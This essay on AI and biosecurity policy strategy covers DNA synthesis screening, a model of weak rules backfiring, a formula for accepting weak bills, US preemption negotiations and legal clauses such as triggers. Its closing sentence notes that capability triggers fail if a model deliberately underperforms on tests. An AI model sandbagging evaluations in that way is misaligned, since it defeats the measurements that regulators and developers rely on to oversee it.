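Laboratories can order custom DNA online. To stop someone from using it to build a dangerous virus, a supplier can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism. These checks matter more as AI models become better at helping people who lack expertise, because even an attacker with excellent instructions needs the DNA.

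Leading suppliers began to coordinate voluntary screening in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. These efforts left large gaps. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

Almost nobody opposes compulsory screening in principle. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that it has support from both American parties and from industry. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to support a legal requirement, because without one their competitors can save money by not screening. Even so, Hopkins lists congressional gridlock among the remaining obstacles.

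The Biden administration wrote screening rules for federally funded buyers of synthetic DNA in 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace them within 90 days, but the new policy didn't appear until 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. It requires researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The requirements will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

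Experts quoted there welcomed the policy but pointed out several gaps. The policy applies only to federally funded researchers and to sequences of at least 50 bases, the units that make up DNA. Esvelt worried that an attacker could get around that minimum length. It covers new DNA-making machines but not the many already in laboratories. The standards agency that has to run the system is not guaranteed enough money to do so.

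Congress could extend the DNA screening requirement for federal grantees to private buyers. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the text of such a law already exists. Screening is also far from universal among suppliers. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

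Sixteen years passed between the first federal guidance and the present policy, even though no powerful group was fighting it. A measure with little opposition is easier to pass, but someone still has to want it enough to spend time on it. Voluntary screening may also have made a law seem less urgent, as the theory of forestalling predicts. However, the suppliers' support for a law suggests they weren't trying to avoid one.

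AI companies also leave many known precautions unused. In SaferAI's ratings of risk management, a company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would score 59%, far above the best actual score. A law that brought every developer up to the best existing practice could therefore improve risk management considerably without requiring anything new, though 59% is still far below the maximum score.

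### A model in which weak rules lower safety

Some weak rules might reduce safety directly, even if no stronger rule was ever likely. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using a mathematical model of two kinds of company. A general developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. Each can spend money to improve the product's safety and performance. They agree beforehand how to split the revenue from the finished product.

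A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The developer then does its part of the work, knowing how the specialist will respond, and the specialist finishes the product. Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing.

The simplest version leaves out performance. Suppose revenue equals the product's final level of safety and the companies split it equally. Each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, so adding 0.2 costs 0.04 and adding 0.4 costs 0.16. The outcomes are then as follows:

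| Minimum for the developer | Minimum for the finished product | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must now make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist still earns a tiny profit, so it stays. The developer saves more than it loses in revenue, and the product ends up slightly less safe than without the rule.

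In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to exactly that minimum, so a rule set just above 0.375 causes a larger drop, of almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on specialists lowers safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Regulating both companies can avoid this problem and even raise their profits. When one company spends money on safety, half of the extra revenue goes to the other, so both spend less than would be best for them jointly. Both would gain if they each promised to spend more, but neither can trust the other to keep the promise. The regulator's two minimums make it enforceable. This might be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

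Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies chose both safety and performance. Weak rules backfired in this game too, mainly when the minimum safety level for specialists was just below the unregulated level and the developer faced little or no regulation.

The model rests on strong assumptions:

- Safety is a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly.
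- Companies always obey the rule or leave the market.
- Customers pay more for safer products.
- Each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.
- Only one general developer exists, so the specialist can't switch to a rival.
- Companies ignore harm to people outside the market.

The first assumption is especially doubtful for frontier AI systems, because nobody can yet reliably measure how likely a system is to escape control. The last assumption means that the model can't show whether a given level of safety is high enough for society.

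The result doesn't apply directly to SB 53, which regulates developers and sets no minimum level of safety. It is more relevant to proposals that regulate only how people use AI. The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on developing models but not on using them. Its federal audits would therefore have needed to be strict enough to set a real minimum for developers. Otherwise a hospital or a small software company might have had to correct dangers that the developer could have prevented more cheaply.

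Competition would probably weaken the effect. If a developer cut its safety spending, its model would become more expensive for specialists to adapt, and they could switch to another developer. The effect should therefore be strongest where specialists depend on a single model and switching would be costly.

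## Whether to accept a weak bill now or hold out for a stronger one

Most consensus measures do some good, so advocates who could get one have to weigh that good against the harm it might do to a stronger measure's chances. The definitions of *p* and *q* make a simple comparison possible. Let *S* be the value of the strong measure and *W* the value of the weak one, and suppose the strong measure would replace the weak one if it passed later. On average:

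- accepting the weak bill yields *qS* + (1 − *q*)*W*;
- refusing it yields *pS*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *W* is 10 and *p* is 20%. Refusing then yields 20. If the weak bill lowers the strong one's chance to 15%, accepting yields 23.5 and is the better choice. If it lowers that chance to 5%, accepting yields only 14.5.

The two choices are equally good when *q* is (*pS* − *W*)/(*S* − *W*), which is about 11% here. The weak bill could therefore cut the strong bill's chance of passing almost in half and still be worth accepting. If *p* is below *W*/*S*, which is 10% here, accepting is better even if it leaves the strong bill no chance of passing.

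These results are sensitive to *p*, which people who have spent years on a strong bill may overestimate. At a *p* of 30%, the break-even value of *q* doubles to 22%.

*W* is also easy to overestimate, because it should include only what the weak bill adds to rules already in force. A federal law that copied California's might add very little, because the state law already binds the largest developers. If *W* is 2, the break-even value of *q* rises from 11% to 18%, so even slight crowding out would make accepting the bill worse than holding out.

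### Second chances and short deadlines

The formula assumes that advocates who refuse the weak bill never get another chance at it. If they had a 50% chance of getting it later should the strong bill fail, refusing would yield 24, slightly more than the 23.5 from accepting when crowding out is mild. If the weak bill were certain to remain available, any crowding out would make refusing better, ignoring the accidents the weak law could have prevented in the meantime.

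If dangerous systems will arrive soon, either choice could be better. Suppose they will arrive in two years, and only laws in force by then will help. The strong measure has less time to pass, so *p* might fall to 8%. Accepting a weak law worth 10 is then better, even if it rules out the strong one. But a law that only requires companies to publish documents might do little about systems that dangerous, and if it is worth only 2, refusing it is better.

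| Invented situation | *p* | *q* | *W* | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild crowding out | 20% | 15% | 10 | 23.5 | 20 |
| Severe crowding out | 20% | 5% | 10 | 14.5 | 20 |
| Mild crowding out, with an even chance of getting the weak bill later | 20% | 15% | 10 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Danger comes soon, and the weak law helps | 8% | 0% | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Danger comes soon, and the weak law hardly helps | 8% | 0% | 2 | 2 | 8 |

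Before accepting a weak bill, people who expect dangerous AI soon should therefore ask whether it would do anything about the danger they expect.

### Endorsing a bill and working for it

No single advocacy group decides whether a bill passes. A group can endorse a weak bill in an afternoon, but campaigning for it might occupy the staff for a year.

Under mild crowding out, a weak law is worth 3.5 more than no weak law. A year's campaign that raised the weak bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points would therefore be worth 0.35. If the same staff could instead raise the strong bill's chance from 20% to 21%, that would be worth about 1. In that case, the group should endorse the weak bill and have its staff work on the strong one.

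Consensus measures usually have other supporters, which is another reason to leave the work to them. But a small campaign might make a large difference for a measure that everyone accepts and nobody pursues, such as DNA synthesis screening.

Endorsing a weak bill can still backfire. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht warned against "poisoned wins", such as support for broad state AI bills that do little about the most dangerous systems. If such a law drove a few start-ups out of business, opponents could blame the safety movement and cite the closures in every later fight. Endorsing early also weakens a group's bargaining power, since sponsors have less reason to improve a bill the group already supports.

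The choice also affects a group's alliances. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes the coalition that defeated preemption in 2025 as a mix of child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon, and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders. An AI safety group that accepted preemption in return for rules on catastrophic risk would get what it wanted, but a child-safety group might lose state laws it had fought for. The AI safety group might then have to campaign alone next time.

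A group can reduce these drawbacks by endorsing a bill conditionally, or by praising its good parts and saying clearly what it won't do. In the carbon-tax experiment, information about the green default's small effect offset the fall in support for the tax.

### Researchers and advocates

Groups also put effort into research, and some advocates think the AI safety movement does far too much of it. In the 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, estimated that the United States had about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. The director counted the equivalent of roughly 200 full-time researchers and 56 full-time advocates using public websites and LinkedIn profiles, but did not publish the names.

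The director had an interest in the result, since the first post in the series was partly an appeal for donations to CAIP, which has since closed. A colleague made a similar appeal in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, expecting advocacy to keep competing for a much smaller pool of money than research. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) gives the ratio as 3.6 to 1, but takes it from the same count. Its author, who runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy, admits to having "skin in this game".

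That essay's other figures don't depend on the count. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI, but the author thought only about three would make some personal sacrifice to push for safety. If so, just informing more members might do little to help a contested measure.

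The director mainly argues that research helps only if someone uses it, so advocates should outnumber researchers, rather than there being three researchers per advocate. The formula supports this when a strong bill is unlikely to pass. Research that makes the bill 10% better is worth 2 if *p* is 20%, but only 0.2 if *p* is 2%. Raising *p* by one percentage point is worth 1 in both cases.

This doesn't establish that more advocates would raise *p* by much. The 2026 essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best methods of persuasion known, changed attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. It concludes that advocates need to repeat their message many times, but the result could also mean that each additional advocate achieves little. Some research is also necessary for a strong bill to be worth passing, since it isn't obvious that even SB 1047 would have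 prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone suggests making what progress current politics allows while building support and drafting stronger rules that could pass after a serious incident. This looks sensible, since policy windows are short.

### Taking a deal while there is leverage

Leicht, who wanted safety advocates to accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules, thought they would lose influence by waiting. One reason was Leading the Future, a political fund that supports light regulation and started with $100 million. It could threaten to spend against any politician who worked with safety groups.

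Leicht thinks joining a larger coalition wouldn't solve this problem. Voters care enough about children and jobs to protect the parts of a bill that deal with them, but opponents could remove a clause on frontier models without much public anger. The other members of the coalition would have little reason to risk their own bill to save that clause.

One offer in 2026 fits this prediction. In *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Stan (2026) reported in June that the administration wanted to block state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on children's online safety, age verification and unauthorised digital copies of people. None of those rules would prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model, so politicians can respond to public concern about AI without addressing catastrophic risk.

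However, the rest of the record since 2025 suggests that waiting improved the offers. In 2025, supporters of preemption offered no meaningful federal standard in return for it. In June 2026 they offered mandatory audits, and in July they added a power to block models.

The change won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had objected to the first draft's preemption but now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, who had concerns about the draft, called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases, which collects politicians' press releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was more reserved, objecting to the bill's lack of whistleblower protection.

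Refusal and cooperation probably both helped produce the better bill. Representative Scott Peters said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he had supported the first draft "so we could develop a better bill", and he credited researchers and advocates with improving it. The sponsors might have ignored critics who refused to discuss the details.

### Waiting for public concern to grow

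According to Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption*, opponents of regulation expect their position to get worse as the public pays more attention to AI, while safety advocates think "time is on their side". If both are right, the industry should offer more as time passes, and advocates should be slow to accept.

Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for waiting. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By November, some House members were proposing a federal minimum that would leave stronger state laws in force.

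But a better proposal protects nobody until it passes, and none had passed by early December. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, judged in late 2025 that the most likely result of that year's negotiations was no deal at all. That may also be the most likely result of later negotiations, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate even when the public is alarmed. Advocates who wait for a better offer also risk attention moving to jobs or a war before Congress acts.

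Refusing a weak bill may also discourage politicians from proposing compromises. In *The Flood*, Leicht criticised Americans for Responsible Innovation for running advertisements against Trahan over the June draft. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children and didn't mention what the draft would do for AI safety. Leicht thought the draft would have failed anyway, but worried that other politicians would conclude that proposing a compromise leads to attacks.

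Trahan, at least, returned with a stronger bill within two months. No one can know how many other legislators stayed away, but a campaign that demands specific changes seems less likely to deter them than one that treats the sponsor as an enemy.

### Weak regulation as bad as none

*The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) argues that weak regulation can be as harmful as none, because it makes the industry's behaviour look legitimate. All three authors work at the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies.

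Taken literally, the claim that a weak law is as bad as none isn't a reason to refuse one, because advocates would lose nothing by accepting it. They should refuse a weak law only if it makes things worse overall, for instance by reducing the chance of a strong law enough to outweigh its own benefits.

The article's main example, a federal law that requires some disclosure and forbids states to go further, does have that effect. Brennan and colleagues call disclosure itself "necessary, and urgent", so they object mostly to the ban on stronger state laws. In the formula, such a ban can easily push *q* below the break-even value.

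They also cite facial recognition in Washington State. As calls to ban its use by police grew in 2019, some technology companies began to support regulation instead of resisting it. With Microsoft's support, the state then passed a law that regulated the technology without banning police from using it.

Later events were less discouraging than the article suggests. In 2021 King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using facial recognition, and Bellingham voters approved a similar ban. The state law may have made a statewide ban less likely, but it didn't stop local governments from going further.

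### A bird in the hand

Salib (2025) gives the opposite advice in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Salib, a law professor sceptical of most AI regulation, was defending New York's RAISE Act against critics who wanted a better federal law. The version sent to the governor required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that would kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

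Salib argued that the critics' objections, such as vague wording and overworked enforcers, apply to almost any law. Rejecting a reasonable bill makes sense only if its opponents can describe a better one and have reason to think legislators will offer it. Salib saw no sign that Congress would do so and thought four years was far too long to wait because AI was improving so fast.

The prediction about Congress was still holding up 18 months later, when no federal safety law had passed. New York's final law was weaker than the version Salib had praised, but accepting it carried little risk of crowding out stronger laws elsewhere, because it left other states free to go further, and Illinois required audits the following year.

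The same test leads to a different result for the federal draft of June 2026. Its critics could describe a better bill, and the sponsors introduced one seven weeks later. Salib's advice is therefore strongest for a state law without a ceiling when nothing better is likely. It is much weaker for a federal law with a ceiling while legislators are still improving their offers.

### Clauses that leave room for stronger rules

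Advocates who can't get a stronger bill may still get a clause that makes one easier to pass later. Suppose a weak bill with a permanent ceiling would cut the strong measure's chance of passing from 20% to 5%. In the earlier example, accepting the weak bill would then yield 14.5, compared with 20 from refusing it. If an expiry date for the ceiling raised the chance to 12%, accepting would yield 20.8, slightly more than refusing.

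#### Floors

In 1999 Congress passed a financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, that let states protect customers more strictly. California did so in 2003, requiring banks to get customers' consent before sharing their data with unrelated companies and letting customers object to sharing between companies with the same owner.

In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that another federal law, on credit reporting, overrode part of the rule about companies with the same owner. Even if one federal law allows stricter state rules, another can block them, so an AI law should state that nothing in related federal laws blocks stricter state rules.

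#### Expiry dates

The credit-reporting law also shows how an expiry date can be useful. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several aspects of credit reporting until 2004. Companies wanted to keep this ban, which gave consumer advocates leverage as the date approached. In 2003 Congress made the ban permanent but also gave Americans a free credit report every year and better protection against identity theft.

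A temporary ceiling on state law can also become permanent with less in return. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Another danger is that the useful part of a law expires too. Roll Call reported that the June 2026 draft would have ended both CAISI's authority and the preemption of state laws after three years. If Congress had then failed to act, states would have regained their powers, but the federal government would have lost its main body for testing models.

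Even laws with broad support can fail this way. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it only for short periods. A dispute about the government's cybersecurity agency was part of the reason. An AI law would be safer if its ceiling had an expiry date and its safety rules stayed in force.

#### Review duties

A review duty requires officials to reconsider a rule at set times. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to review its air-quality standards at least every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 but didn't tighten it until 2008, after an environmental group sued to force a review. The new limit was one-tenth of the old one.

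The duty eventually worked because outsiders could sue over missed deadlines and the agency could change the limit itself. California's SB 53 requires only yearly recommendations, which legislators can ignore.

#### Power for an agency to tighten the rules

Congress can let an agency tighten rules without a new law, much as the Montreal Protocol let its members speed up cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals if two-thirds of them agreed. A 2009 law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes and let it add other tobacco products later. E-cigarettes had barely reached American shops at the time, and the FDA brought them under the law in 2016. An AI regulator would need similar authority to cover small models that turn out to be dangerous.

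However, an agency might not use its power. The 2009 law also let the FDA restrict ingredients, and in 2022 the agency proposed banning menthol cigarettes. The Biden administration delayed the decision, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Courts can also block an agency from acting. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress should spell out any power it wants the agency to have.

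#### Triggers

A trigger makes a stricter rule apply automatically when something measurable happens. Under American clean-air law, a region that misses its deadline for reducing ozone moves into a stricter category. This happened to the Denver area in 2022, and petrol stations there later had to sell cleaner-burning fuel, with no new vote needed in Congress.

An AI law could include requirements that take effect when a model reaches a certain capability threshold. For example, developers might need a licence once a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Companies already use such thresholds voluntarily. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping to make such weapons.

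Voluntary triggers fail when companies rewrite them, and a legal trigger can fail if legislators put off setting the threshold, as governments did in Seoul. Measuring whether a model has crossed the threshold is a harder problem. Anthropic's approach helps when tests are inconclusive, because the stricter rule applies unless the company can show that the model is below the threshold. It doesn't help if a model deliberately performs badly on the test.
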